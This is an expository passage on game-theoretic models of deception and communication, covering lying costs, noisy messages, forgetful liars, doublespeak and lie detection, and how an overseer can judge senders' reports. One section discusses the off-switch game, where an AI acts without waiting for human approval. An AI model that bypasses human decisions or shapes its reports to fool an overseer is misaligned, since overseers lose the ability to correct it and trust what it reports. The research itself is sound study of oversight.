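Kartik's sender loses utility by saying something false even if nobody believes it. Eilat and Neeman (2023), in *Communication with endogenous deception costs*, assume instead that the sender loses utility only by misleading the receiver. The loss depends on the distance between the belief the sender's message produces and the belief the expected message would have produced. The steady exaggeration of 0.2 would then cause no loss, since the receiver expects it and isn't misled.

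In their first example, translated to the shop, a third of machines are good, and a customer buys if she thinks a machine has at least a one-half chance of being good. The seller earns 1 from any sale. If deception is free, she ignores him and never buys. Suppose instead that deception costs him the difference between the probability she ends up with and the one she should have had. If she believes him, calling a bad machine good gains him a sale worth 1 but moves her belief from 0 to 1, which costs him 1. He gains nothing by lying, so honesty is an equilibrium.

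Raising the penalty for deception even further can hurt the customer. If the penalty is infinite, the seller can commit to any rule, and his best one is to praise every good machine and half of the bad ones. Half of the machines he praises are then good, which is enough for the customer to buy them, so she buys two thirds of the time. Half of her purchases are mistakes, and she does no better on average than if she never bought anything. She knows how often praised machines are good, so the seller isn't deceiving her. Full honesty is still an equilibrium at this penalty, but the seller prefers the one where he also praises bad machines.

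Eilat and Neeman also apply the idea to the economic adviser. The adviser's payoff falls by α for each unit by which the adviser shifts the receiver's estimate. If the receiver believes every report, a very small exaggeration gains the adviser about 2b per unit, so full honesty is an equilibrium when α is at least 2b. When α is smaller, the adviser's best equilibrium has the same intervals as cheap talk with a bias of b − α/2. For example, if b = 0.1, full honesty is an equilibrium when α is 0.2. When α is 0.1, the adviser's best equilibrium has the same three intervals as cheap talk with a bias of 0.05, and the receiver's loss is 0.016, down from 0.031 when α is zero.

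Here the adviser reveals either every state or only intervals, whereas Kartik's sender reveals low states exactly and high states as a group. Eilat and Neeman attribute this difference to measuring the cost by beliefs, but the shape of the cost matters too. In Kartik's quadratic example, the sender always gains from some exaggeration because the first small lie has almost no cost, while here even the first small deception has a cost of α per unit.

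### When the receiver doesn't know the cost

All of these inferences require the receiver to know the sender's cost of lying, k. Suppose instead that k is 0.5 for half of all senders and 2 for the rest, and only the sender knows which. The sender's bias is 0.1, and the range of possible states is so wide that a single report reveals nothing about k. The receiver's best response is to subtract the average exaggeration, 0.1 in equilibrium, from the report.

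| Sender's k | Exaggeration if the receiver knows k | Exaggeration if she doesn't | Error in her action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0.03 too high |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.03 too low |

The overseer is right on average but wrong about each sender, and she believes the more scrupulous one too little. Two senders may report numbers 0.07 apart about the same state. But each sender exaggerates by a constant amount as long as its bias and lying cost k stay the same, so if its report rises by 0.1, the state has risen by 0.1, whatever the value of k. The overseer can therefore compare one sender's reports with each other without knowing its lying cost, but she can't reliably compare reports from different senders.

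Near the top of a bounded scale, senders in a range of states all make the maximum claim, so the receiver can't tell those states apart. The range starts at a cutoff that depends on k, the strength of the sender's aversion to lying. In Kartik's example, halving k from 0.5 to 0.25 lowers the cutoff from 0.76 to 0.62, so a receiver who doesn't know k can't tell how wide the range is.

A receiver who measures a sender's exaggeration by checking its reports afterwards learns only the ratio b/k. A sender with bias b = 0.1 and k = 0.5 overstates by 0.2, and so does one with b = 0.2 and k = 1. An overseer could tell them apart by adding a known penalty for exaggeration. If the penalty raises both senders' k by 0.5 and the receiver adjusts to the change, the first sender's exaggeration falls to 0.10 and the second's to 0.13.

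Education is also a weaker signal when employers can't see how hard each worker finds studying. Suppose half of all workers are able, and a fifth of the less able find studying as easy as able workers do. They will also study for two years, so only five in six educated workers are able, and the wage for educated workers falls to about 93. Education then shows that a worker finds studying easy, which is only partly a sign of ability.

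With certificates, the customer may not know whether a silent seller has one. If half the sellers at every grade have no certificate, silence implies an average grade of about 2.6. Sellers with a certified 1 or 2 can pass as uncertified by staying silent, so the unravelling stops at grade 3.

Where the only penalty is for deception, full honesty requires every possible sender to have an α of at least 2b. If b = 0.1 and the receiver believes every report, senders with an α of 0.1 will overstate by 0.05. Full honesty therefore can't be an equilibrium if such senders are possible, however rare they are.

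The receiver in Bertomeu's model knows the cost of distorting a report but not the reference point the sender starts from. Two senders who see the same state and have the same bias will then usually report different numbers, so disagreement alone is not evidence that their preferences differ.

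## Errors, random messages and uninformed senders

So far, receivers have usually heard exactly what the sender said, and most senders have known the state. But messages can get lost or garbled, and some senders know nothing about the state. Both make messages vary for reasons unrelated to the sender's preferences. They also change what senders are willing to say, sometimes for the better.

### A pigeon that may not arrive

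In 1991, Roger Myerson described a game in which the players can communicate usefully by unreliable carrier pigeon but not by a reliable channel. The game has two states and three actions, and the pigeon arrives half the time. In *Noisy talk*, Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007) believe this was the first discussion of how noise can improve communication.

In one such game, the state is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the receiver can choose 0, ½ or 1. Losses are again squared distances, and the sender's bias is 0.6. In state 0, the sender's ideal action is 0.6, so it likes ½ best, then 1, then 0. In state 1, its ideal action is 1.6, so it prefers higher actions.

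When messages always arrive, the receiver chooses ½ in every equilibrium, so messages don't affect its choice. For example, if the sender said "high" in state 1 and "low" in state 0, the receiver would choose 0 after "low". A sender in state 0 would then say "high" instead, because it prefers 1 to 0.

Now suppose the sender releases a pigeon only in state 1, and half of all pigeons get lost. If the pigeon arrives, the receiver knows that the state is 1 and chooses 1. If no pigeon arrives, either the state is 0 (probability ½) or the state is 1 and the pigeon got lost (probability ¼). The receiver therefore puts the probability of state 1 at ⅓ and chooses ½.

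A sender in state 0 likes this best, so it keeps its pigeon at home. A sender in state 1 releases its pigeon for an even chance of getting 1 instead of ½. The receiver's expected loss falls from 0.25 to 0.19, and the sender's from 0.61 to 0.40.

This works only if at least a third of pigeons get lost. If fewer did, a receiver who saw no pigeon would be confident enough of state 0 to choose 0, and senders in state 0 would start releasing pigeons too.

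### Messages that arrive garbled

Blume and colleagues add errors to Crawford and Sobel's model. With probability ε, the receiver sees a random message instead of the one the sender chose, and it can't tell that this has happened. Neither the chance of an error nor the random message depends on the state or on what the sender said. The receiver's belief after message m is

μ(θ | m) = [(1 − ε)σ(m | θ) + εg(m)] f(θ) / ∫ [(1 − ε)σ(m | θ′) + εg(m)] f(θ′) dθ′

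Here f(θ) is the receiver's belief before hearing anything, σ(m | θ) is how often a sender in state θ chooses m, and g(m) is how often an error produces m. The denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1. The same reasoning gives the chance that m is an error:

P(error | m) = εg(m) / [(1 − ε)σ̄(m) + εg(m)]

where σ̄(m) is how often senders choose m, averaged over all states. Even when errors are rare overall, a message that senders hardly ever choose may well be one.

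The sender can't affect whether an error happens or what it produces, so it only has to consider the case where its message gets through. In that case it faces the same choice as it would without errors, so the states that lead to any one action still form an interval. Blume and colleagues also prove that no equilibrium reveals every state, even if the range of states is unbounded.

Errors make the choice of words within an interval matter, whereas without them the economic adviser can choose freely. When there are errors, the receiver should be more suspicious of a word that advisers seldom use, and it will respond the same way to two words for the same interval only if advisers use them in the same proportions as errors produce them.

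The boundary between intervals also depends on the share of all possible words that each interval uses. With b = 0.1, two intervals and errors in 10% of messages, the boundary is at 0.28 if every error looks like a "high" message and at 0.37 if every error looks like a "low" one. It can also be anywhere between those values, whereas without errors it must be at 0.3.

### How a few errors can improve communication

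Suppose that b = 0.1 and one message in 126 is an error. Blume and colleagues give this equilibrium:

| State | Sender's message | Receiver's action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.04 | any unreserved message, chosen at random | 0.10 |
| 0.04 to 0.32 | first reserved message | 0.18 |
| 0.32 to 1 | second reserved message | 0.66 |

There are infinitely many possible messages, so a random error has no chance of producing either reserved one. A receiver who hears a reserved message therefore knows that it is genuine and chooses the midpoint of its interval. Every error produces an unreserved message, and without errors only 4% of states would produce one. So although fewer than 1% of all messages are errors, 1/6 of unreserved messages are. A receiver who hears an unreserved message chooses 5/6 × 0.02 + 1/6 × 0.5 = 0.10.

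Without errors, the receiver would choose 0.02 after these messages. A sender in state 0.04, who wants 0.14, would much prefer 0.18 to 0.02, and the lowest interval would collapse. With errors, that sender is indifferent between 0.10 and 0.18. The receiver's caution raises its action in low states, the direction the sender wants, so a third interval becomes possible.

The receiver's expected loss falls only from 0.0308 to 0.0300. If it had the three intervals without errors, its loss would be 0.0280. Losing the information in one message out of 126 raises this to 0.0285, and not knowing which messages are errors raises it further to 0.0300.

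Lost messages work equally well. Senders in the lowest interval can stay silent. A receiver who hears nothing then has to consider that a message from a higher interval may have been lost, as in the pigeon example.

### When errors help, and by how much

For a uniform state and squared losses, Blume and colleagues prove that a small enough chance of error can make both players better off at almost every bias below ½. The exceptions are biases equal to 1/(2N²) for a whole number N greater than 1, such as 1/8, 1/18 and 1/32. If the bias is at least ¼, cheap talk without errors is useless, but any chance of error, however large, makes some communication possible.

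At the best error rate, the receiver's loss is b(1 − b)/3. Goltsman and colleagues had shown that the receiver can't do better than this even with an impartial mediator who passes on recommendations. For b = 0.1, the best rate is one in 126, so errors reduce the loss by at most about 3%. They help more when the bias is large. With b = 0.3, the best rate is about 13%, which lowers the loss from 0.083 to 0.070. In that equilibrium, more than half of the vague messages that reach the receiver are errors.

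These results show that a better equilibrium exists, but not that the players will reach it. The players would have to agree on which messages to reserve, and other equilibria with the same error rate can be worse. Blume and colleagues also don't know which equilibrium is best when the error rate is fixed.

When players want the same thing, errors can only hurt them, and can lead even an unbiased sender to exaggerate. Suppose a fifth of messages are errors and the receiver expects the sender to tell the literal truth. After hearing 0.9, the receiver chooses 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. An unbiased sender in state 0.9 would do better to say 1, because the receiver would then choose exactly 0.9. So when messages are unreliable, overstating high states doesn't prove that a sender is biased.

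The players can avoid this problem if senders use only a few of many available words, because most errors will then produce words that no sender uses, and the receiver can recognise these as errors. But with eleven evenly spaced states and only eleven words, Blume and colleagues' condition implies that senders can't reveal every state once the error rate exceeds 1/9.

### Randomness that the players create together

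In *The art of conversation*, Krishna and Morgan (2004) let the players talk for more than one round. In the first round, the sender reveals which of two parts of the scale contains the state, while both players announce random numbers. These numbers determine whether the meeting is a "success" or a "failure", and the sender reveals more only after a success.

With b = 0.1, the sender can begin by saying whether the state is above or below 0.2. If it is below 0.2, the conversation ends and the receiver chooses 0.1. If it is above 0.2, the meeting succeeds with probability 5/9. After a success, the sender says whether the state is below or above 0.4, and the receiver chooses 0.3 or 0.7 accordingly. After a failure, the receiver chooses 0.6.

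The players can produce a probability of 5/9 by each naming a whole number from 1 to 9 at the same moment. They add the two numbers, subtract 9 if the total is above 9, and call the meeting a success if the result is 5 or less. As long as one player picks evenly at random, the other can't change the odds.

A sender in state 0.2 wants 0.3. If it says "below", it gets 0.1 and loses 0.04. If it says "above", it loses nothing after a success and 0.09 after a failure. Failure has a probability of 4/9, so the expected loss is also 0.04. The sender will admit to a low state because claiming a higher one exposes it to the uncertain result of the meeting. The receiver's expected loss is 0.0300, the same as with the best error rate. Krishna and Morgan's result depends on the sender disliking risk, whereas errors can help even when losses are proportional to distance.

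Neither player could run this lottery alone. The receiver always wants more information, so it would declare every meeting a success. The sender would declare whichever result it preferred in each state. In state 0.45, for example, it would declare a failure to get 0.6 instead of 0.7.

The random numbers say nothing about the economy, but they determine what the sender says next. In state 0.35, the same sender says "between 0.2 and 0.4" after a success and only "above 0.2" after a failure. An overseer who read the reports without seeing the lottery might think the second answer was evasive. *Long Cheap Talk* (Aumann and Hart, 2003) studies two-person games where one player is better informed, and shows more generally that long conversations can achieve more than a single message.

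### Senders who know nothing

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that a bullshitter, who ignores the truth, does more harm than a liar, who knows the truth and hides it. *Bayesian Bullshit* tests this claim by adding uninformed senders to Crawford and Sobel's model. These senders want to pass for informed ones, and they gain nothing by learning the state.

The effect of uninformed senders depends on whether they want high or low actions. The table compares them with mechanical errors when b = 0.2 and the players use two messages. In every row but the first, one message in sixteen is unrelated to the state.

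| Source of the uninformative messages | State where informed senders switch to "high" | Action after "low" | Action after "high" | Receiver's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.061 |
| uninformed senders who want high actions | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.55 | 0.063 |
| errors, "low" and "high" equally likely | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.056 |
| uninformed senders who want low actions | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.053 |

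Uninformed senders who want high actions always say "high". They make "high" less informative and slightly reduce the range of states in which informed senders say "low". *Bayesian Bullshit* proves that this always hurts both the receiver and informed senders.

Uninformed senders who want low actions always say "low". In the last row, a quarter of all "low" messages come from them, so the receiver chooses 0.20 after "low" instead of 0.10, the midpoint of the states in which informed senders say it. As with errors, this makes "low" more attractive to informed senders, so they use it in more states. The two intervals become more equal in length, which more than makes up for the uninformative messages.

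Mechanical errors affect both messages, so their effect lies in between. The third row also describes uninformed senders who are equally likely to want high or low actions. *Bayesian Bullshit* finds that the receiver can benefit in that case too, if uninformed senders are rare enough.

Frankfurt's claim is therefore too general, but it is sometimes right. With b = 0.1 and two messages, even a few uninformed senders who want low actions leave the receiver worse off, because the two intervals were already fairly equal. *Bayesian Bullshit* also finds that a third message helps only if most senders are informed.

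### Senders who misjudge their own competence

A sender can also be wrong about how much it knows. In *Confidence and competence in communication* (Kawamura, 2015), the sender sees a signal s that is either exactly right or unrelated to the state. The sender thinks the signal is right with probability c, the receiver thinks it is right with probability p, and each knows what the other thinks. Kawamura calls the sender overconfident if c is greater than p and underconfident if c is less than p, regardless of whose belief is correct.

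Suppose the sender has no bias, c = 0.9 and p = 0.6. After a signal of 0.9, the sender wants the receiver to choose 0.86, but a receiver who learned the signal would choose 0.74. After a signal of 0.1, the sender wants 0.14 and the receiver would choose 0.26. The sender is therefore tempted to overstate high signals and understate low ones. An underconfident sender is tempted to make every report more moderate.

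For any signal s, the gap between the action the sender wants and the one the receiver would choose is

b + (c − p)(s − ½)

Overconfidence pushes high and low reports in opposite directions, unlike a constant bias. In principle, an overseer who could compare reports with signals at both ends of the scale could tell overconfidence from a constant bias.

In equilibrium, extreme messages are less precise than moderate ones if the sender is overconfident, and more precise if it is underconfident. A severely underconfident sender who can say "yes", "no" or "not sure" will say "not sure" most of the time. The receiver may do better by allowing only "yes" and "no", so that the sender cannot exaggerate or moderate. Kawamura finds that a severely underconfident sender may even prefer not to communicate at all, and suggests that this explains why people with low self-esteem avoid giving opinions.

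Slight overconfidence improves communication if the sender is also moderately biased. With a bias of b = 0.1 and overconfidence of c − p = 0.2, the gap between the actions the sender and receiver prefer is zero at the bottom of the scale and 0.2 at the top. The receiver doubts the signal, so it chooses a higher action after low signals, much as it does when there are errors.

### When a human and an AI want the same thing

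In the original off-switch game, an AI system can act, switch itself off, or wait for a human to decide whether it should act. The human knows her own preferences and everything the AI knows, so an AI that shares her preferences can always leave the decision to her. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) instead gives each player information that the other lacks.

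In one of their examples, a human wants to delete some files. She knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and the AI knows whether the code it has is legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0. All four combinations are equally likely. Not running the code gives both players zero, and running it gives both the following payoff.

| Version | Legacy code | Modern code |
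|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always waits, the human does best to approve only on version 2.0, for an average payoff of 1. The average rises to 1.75 if the AI runs legacy code without asking and waits only when the code is modern. The human can then also infer from the AI's waiting that the code is modern.

Garber and colleagues model the AI's messages as cheap talk and show that letting the AI send messages makes it wait more often if it has enough of them to report everything it sees. With fewer messages, it may wait less than it would with none.

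The next example is adapted from theirs. The AI sees X, Y or Z, the human sees 1, 2, 3 or 4, and all twelve combinations are equally likely. The table gives the shared payoff from acting. (Garber and colleagues' version, on the same scale, has 1 instead of 1.5 in the Z column. Always waiting then does as well with two messages as the policy they describe, so their example needs a small change to prove the point.)

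| Human sees | AI sees X | AI sees Y | AI sees Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | −10 | −1 |
| 2 | −10 | 5 | −1 |
| 3 | −10 | −10 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Without messages, the AI always waits and the human approves only when she sees 4. In column Z, this earns 10 in total over the four rows, compared with 9.5 if the AI acts without asking.

With two messages, the AI's priority is to tell the human whether it has seen X or Y, because confusing them greatly reduces the payoff. This leaves no separate message for Z. If Z shares a message with Y, the human will approve when she sees 2 or 4, and waiting in column Z will earn only 9. The AI therefore acts without asking when it sees Z, and waits only two thirds of the time. With three messages, it can report everything it sees and goes back to always waiting. Garber and colleagues show that, with other probabilities, adding one message can make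 an AI that always waited almost never wait.

An AI that only sometimes asks may therefore share its overseer's goal completely. Garber and colleagues don't conclude that such an AI should be free to avoid shutdown, because the payoffs in such a model may leave out some of what people care about. Their results also assume a perfectly rational human who loses nothing by answering, and they describe the best possible joint policy, which actual systems may not find.

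### What one odd message can show

Suppose an overseer who received "high" later learns that the state was low. As in earlier examples, 80% of senders are aligned and truthful, and the rest always say "high". Suppose also that errors turn "high" into "low" and "low" into "high" equally often. If 1% of messages are errors, the sender is biased with probability 0.96. If 20% are errors, the probability is 0.50, and if half are, it stays at the initial 0.20. The message and the state are the same in all three cases, so an overseer with no idea of the error rate can't tell whether the message was probably a mistake or a lie.

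*Underreaction and dynamic inconsistency in communication games under noise* (2023) studies a receiver that doesn't know the error rate and guards against the worst case. The sender and receiver have the same interests, and the sender can ignore this uncertainty. But after hearing a message, the receiver reacts to it less than it would have planned to beforehand, staying closer to what it would have done without a message.

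An overseer can sometimes estimate the error rate from messages that no sender would choose. Suppose there are a hundred possible words, senders use only ten, and an error is equally likely to produce any of the hundred. If 9% of the words received are among the other ninety, the error rate is about 10%. Only about 1% of the remaining messages are then errors, so an odd one is unlikely to be an accident. This method doesn't detect uninformed senders, because they choose the same words as informed ones.

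## What theory says about inconsistent statements

A suspect tells police on Monday that he spent the night of a burglary at home, and on Thursday that he spent it at his sister's. At least one statement is false. He may have lied and then forgotten the lie, misremembered, or wanted two officers to believe different things. Game theorists have mostly modelled these possibilities separately, and a contradiction means something different in each case.

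### A liar with a perfect memory

Asking twice doesn't help an investigator against a rational liar who remembers everything he has said. If she hears both answers before she acts, the pair is just one longer message, and everything that holds for single messages holds for it. A guilty suspect can give any pair of answers an innocent one would give, and the second answer carries no more penalty than the first. So if every suspect wants to seem innocent, all the pairs of answers that suspects actually give must lead to the same action, as with the messages of the salesperson paid per sale.

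The argument also covers honest slips. If innocent suspects sometimes contradict themselves, a guilty one can contradict himself equally often. (The longer conversations that Krishna and Morgan study do help, but only because the receiver speaks too.)

### Liars who forget what they said

In *Communication with forgetful liars*, Jehiel (2021) changes one assumption, so that a suspect who lies forgets what the lie was. The suspect always remembers the facts, and if he told the truth, he remembers having told it.

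The state is the suspect's level of innocence, which takes one of a limited number of values from 0 (fully guilty) to 1 (completely innocent). The suspect states his level in each of two rounds. The investigator then chooses an action equal to the average of the levels she still thinks possible. The suspect wants this action to be as high as possible.

A liar has to guess in the second round what he said in the first. Jehiel assumes the liar is an occasional player who has heard about the lies other suspects tell, but not which suspects tell which lies. He therefore treats his own first-round lie as a random draw from all the lies suspects tell in that round. Jehiel also assumes that suspects slightly prefer not to lie. If a suspect twice makes a claim that nobody makes in equilibrium, the investigator believes it. If he contradicts himself unexpectedly, she chooses 0.

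Suppose there are five equally likely levels. In one equilibrium, suspects behave as follows.

| True level | Suspect's answer in both rounds | Investigator's action |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 0.25 | 1 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.42 |

A fully guilty suspect would prefer to claim 0.75 on both Monday and Thursday, but by Thursday he would have forgotten his first claim. Since every liar in this equilibrium claims 1, he would assume that he had too, say 1, and contradict himself. Claiming 1 both times is the only lie he can repeat consistently, and it gives him a payoff of 0.42. A suspect at 0.5 does better by telling the truth, which he will remember.

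Jehiel proves that in any equilibrium where nobody randomises, either everyone tells the truth or there is exactly one lie, told by everyone below some cutoff. Universal truth-telling is fragile, because a suspect who had lied would have to be convinced that he had claimed to be fully guilty. The common lie needn't be a claim of complete innocence. With the same five levels, in one equilibrium only the fully guilty lie, and they claim 0.25.

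No suspect contradicts himself in any of these equilibria. The second question works by making most lies too risky to tell, so an investigator who judged it by how many contradictions it produced would think it useless. If a suspect did contradict himself, that would point to his memory rather than his preferences, because all suspects want the same thing.

### When nearly the full truth comes out

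With five levels, the investigator gains little: her expected loss is 0.108, compared with 0.125 if she learned nothing. With 101 equally likely levels, and complete innocence still the common lie, only suspects at 0.12 or below lie. The investigator chooses about 0.13 after a claim of complete innocence, and her expected loss is 0.008, compared with 0.085 if she learned nothing. Jehiel proves that her loss approaches zero in every equilibrium without randomisation as the levels become more numerous and closer together, as long as none is much more likely than the others.

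The reason resembles the unravelling argument about sellers with certificates. A suspect who tells the truth twice is believed, as if he had proved his level, unless his true level is the common lie, complete innocence. The completely innocent suspect is therefore like a seller who has no certificate. As the number of levels grows, completely innocent suspects become a smaller share of all suspects, and fewer guilty ones can hide among them.

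"Nearly the full truth" is an average, though. In this example, about nine tenths of the remaining loss comes from completely innocent suspects, whom the investigator treats as almost fully guilty. The condition on probabilities is also strict. If half of all suspects are completely innocent and the rest are spread evenly over the other 100 levels, everyone at 0.72 or below can claim complete innocence, and the investigator chooses 0.73 after that claim. In most police work, complete innocence is presumably far more common than any particular degree of guilt.

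### When several lies survive

An equilibrium can include several different lies if liars randomise. In one equilibrium of the five-level example, suspects at 0 and 0.25 claim 1 about 30% of the time and 0.75 about 70% of the time, choosing afresh in each round.

| Two answers | Who gives them | Investigator's action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | the completely innocent and some liars | 0.87 |
| 0.75 and 0.75 | suspects at 0.75 and some liars | 0.44 |
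| one of each | liars only | 0.125 |

Claiming 1 benefits the liar more than the other lie does if he stays consistent, but he is less likely to stay consistent, so the two lies are equally attractive. These liars contradict themselves 42% of the time, and each contradiction proves that they lied.

Several lies can also survive without randomising if suspects at different levels want different actions. In an example of Jehiel's, with numbers filled in, the levels are 0, 0.2, 0.8 and 1, all equally likely, and every suspect wants an action 0.1 above his true level. Suspects at 0 and 0.2 say 0.2, and those at 0.8 and 1 say 1. The investigator chooses 0.1 after hearing 0.2 and 0.9 after hearing 1. In the second round, a liar thinks he is equally likely to have said 0.2 or 1 in the first. Since a liar at 0 wants a low action and one at 0.8 wants a high one, each still picks the same lie again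 and stays consistent. But with many closely spaced levels, only one lie survives here too, as long as every suspect wants an action at least some fixed amount above his true level.

The investigator does worst against a liar who knows his own habits. Suppose suspects at 0.1 always claim 0.9, those at 0.2 always claim 0.8, and so on. A suspect who knows he lies this way can work out his forgotten lie from the facts, which he still remembers. Jehiel shows that the investigator may then learn almost nothing, however many levels there are. In the evenly spread case, she chooses about ½ whatever she hears. Asking twice is therefore a much better test of people who rarely lie about such things than of practised liars.

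### How to question a forgetful liar

A suspect is unlikely to forget whether he said he was innocent. Jehiel therefore extends the model to a liar who may remember how innocent he claimed to be but forgets the details. The true level is now the sum of two details, A and B. The investigator asks for both in the first interview, in random order, and for one of them, chosen at random, in the second.

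The results are then much the same as before. Suspects can keep up a lie without randomising only if its two details are equal, because they then give the same answer whichever detail she asks for. With many closely spaced levels, she again learns nearly everything.

If she always asks for detail A in the second interview, the method fails. Liars can set A to zero every time and put the whole false claim into B, which she never asks about again. They can then lie as if they had perfect memories. So the second question has to be unpredictable. Jehiel connects this with experimental evidence for asking suspects to recall events in an unusual order.

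It can also be a mistake for the investigator to fix her responses in advance. Suppose she commits to choosing an action close to 1 whenever a suspect claims complete innocence twice. Then there is an equilibrium in which every suspect makes that claim, every liar can easily guess what he said earlier, and she learns nothing. Without the commitment, she would have discounted a claim that everybody made.

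### What one contradiction shows

In Jehiel's model, honest suspects never contradict themselves, but honest suspects in real cases misremember, and their statements may also get garbled before they reach the investigator. A contradiction is then evidence of lying only if liars contradict themselves more often than honest people do.

Suppose that 10% of senders are lying and that honest senders contradict themselves 15% of the time. (All the rates in this example are illustrative, not measured.) If liars contradict themselves 40% of the time, the probability that a sender who contradicts himself is lying is

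(0.10 × 0.40) / (0.10 × 0.40 + 0.90 × 0.15) = 0.04 / 0.175 ≈ 0.23

| Liars who contradict themselves | Chance of lying after a contradiction | Chance of lying after consistent answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 12% |
| 15% | 10% | 10% |
| 40% | 23% | 7% |
| 100% | 43% | 0% |

In the first row, liars always tell the same story, as in Jehiel's equilibria without randomising. A contradiction then shows that the sender is honest, and consistency raises the chance that he is lying from 10% to 12%. In the last row, every liar contradicts himself, but most senders who do so are still honest, because honest senders are nine times as common as liars. An overseer who doesn't know how often liars contradict themselves can't tell whether a contradiction should make her more or less suspicious.

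The first row also can't last if liars have good memories and know how the overseer reasons. If contradictions earned trust, these liars would contradict themselves on purpose until they did so as often as honest senders, and contradictions would no longer help the overseer tell the two apart. Forgetful liars can't control how often they contradict themselves as precisely, so their contradictions can remain informative.

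### One sender, two audiences

Senders sometimes contradict themselves for reasons unrelated to memory. In *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, Farrell and Gibbons (1989) study a sender who knows which of two states is true and speaks to two receivers, separately or together. Each receiver chooses between two actions and wants the one that matches the state.

One of their examples is a firm that wants a bond-rating agency to think its profits are high and its union to think they are low. Suppose the firm gains from misleading either audience, but how much it gains from each depends on its profits.

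| Firm's profits | Value to the firm of a good rating | Value to the firm of a low wage demand |
|---|---|---|
| high | 3 | 1 |
| low | 1 | 3 |

In private, the firm can't tell either audience anything useful, because whatever its profits, it wants a good rating from one and a low wage demand from the other. In public, both hear the same statement, so the firm has to choose between these goals. Whether profits are high or low, telling the truth is worth 3 to the firm and lying is worth 1. The firm therefore tells the truth in public, and both audiences can believe it. Farrell and Gibbons call this mutual discipline.

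Now suppose an overseer compares the firm's private statements and finds that it told the agency that profits were high and the union that they were low. This contradiction points to the audiences. It reveals what the firm wants from each of them and nothing about its profits, because the firm would have said the same two things in either state. (Strictly, if both audiences ignore private talk, the firm has no positive reason to say anything in particular. It has a reason to contradict itself if there is some chance that they believe it.)

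A second audience can also make a sender less honest. Suppose a firm gains 2 from telling its investors the truth about whether its market is strong or weak, but always wants a potential rival to think the market is weak. If misleading the rival about a strong market is worth 1, the firm is honest in public. If it is worth 3, the firm is no longer honest in public, although it would still tell its investors the truth in private. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion.

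Suppose this firm always tells the rival in private that the market is weak. Its statements then conflict exactly when the market is strong, and the one to the investors is true. An overseer who made the firm repeat everything in public would remove the contradiction, but the investors would lose their information. Forcing a sender to be consistent is therefore a good idea with the first firm but a bad one with the second. However, Farrell and Gibbons prove that a sender who would be honest with each audience in private has no reason to lie to both together.

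A sender may also avoid public statements that it could make truthfully. For example, a boss may want to keep both candidates for a promotion, each of whom will stay as long as she has a chance. If he announces the winner, the other leaves, so he may prefer to be vague.

### Doublespeak

Cheng and Hsiaw (2023) show in *Bayesian Doublespeak* that a receiver may never learn the truth about an unchanging state, even if the sender makes statements about it forever. They also show that rational receivers who hear the same messages can disagree permanently.

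The state is 0 or 1. Each period, the sender gets a new signal about the state that is right 75% of the time, then sends a message of 0 or 1. A good sender wants receivers to act on the true state, so it reports every signal as received. Its messages still often contradict each other, because a quarter of its signals are wrong. A malevolent sender wants receivers to act on the wrong state, so it reports the opposite of every signal.

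After a very large number of messages, suppose 75% are 1s. Either the state is 1 and the sender is good, or the state is 0 and the sender is malevolent. More messages can't separate these two cases, because they only confirm the figure of 75%. A receiver who initially thought the two states equally likely and gave the sender an 80% chance of being good ends up 80% sure that the state is 1. One who gave it a 30% chance of being good ends up 70% sure that the state is 0. They have read the same messages, know the same rules of the game and make no mistakes in reasoning. (For this to be an equilibrium, receivers who trust the sender must outnumber those who do the opposite of what it recommends.)

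A sender who wants receivers to choose 1 in either state doesn't say 1 every time, because receivers would see that it wasn't reporting its signals. Instead, it deliberately contradicts itself, saying 1 at random 75% of the time whatever its signals show, so that its record looks like that of a good sender in state 1. Suppose a receiver initially thinks the two states are equally likely and the sender has an 80% chance of being good. If 75% of the messages are 1s, the receiver puts the chance of state 1 at 83%, however long the record.

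The biased sender's preferences shape how it produces contradictions, but the contradictions don't reveal those preferences. Good and biased senders contradict themselves equally often, in a minority of their messages, as in the row of the earlier table where liars and honest senders both do so 15% of the time.

Cheng and Hsiaw find that limiting a sender to one message can be better than allowing unlimited messages. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 30% chance that the sender is good rather than malevolent, and a 20% chance that the state is 1. The receivers trust the sender, and without any messages they would act as if the state were 1. The regulator therefore gives them a 20% chance of acting correctly if they hear nothing. With unlimited messages the chance is 30%, because they will be right only if the sender is good. With one message it is 40%, because a malevolent sender whose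 only signal is wrong will reverse it and accidentally tell the truth.

Letting receivers pay to check the state doesn't eliminate doublespeak, because too few of them check in equilibrium. A sender's concern for its reputation makes full honesty possible for more kinds of sender and discourages senders from reversing signals, but with some kinds of sender it leaves only babbling.

### When the receiver sometimes detects a lie

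A contradiction can also serve as an imperfect lie detector. Balbuzanov (2019), in *Lies and consequences*, adds a lie detector to a game like that of the economic adviser. Each message has a literal meaning, as in Kartik's model of lying costs. The receiver learns that a false message is false with probability p, and a true message never sets off the detector. Balbuzanov credits an early paper by Dziuda and Salas with the suggestion that lies may be detected this way because liars with limited memories contradict themselves.

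Even a weak detector can be enough for the receiver to learn the exact state. Suppose b = 0.1 and the receiver chooses 0 after catching a false claim of 0.5. A sender in state 0.4 would get its favourite action, 0.5, if its lie went undetected, but would lose 0.25 if caught. The truth costs it only 0.01, so it won't lie even if the chance of detection is one in twenty. For squared losses, Balbuzanov proves that full revelation is possible when b is at most ¼ and p lies between

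½ − ½√(1 − 16b²) and ½ + ½√(1 − 4b²/(1 − 2b)²)

With b = 0.1, this range runs from about 4% to 98%. With b = 0.2, it runs from 20% to 87%.

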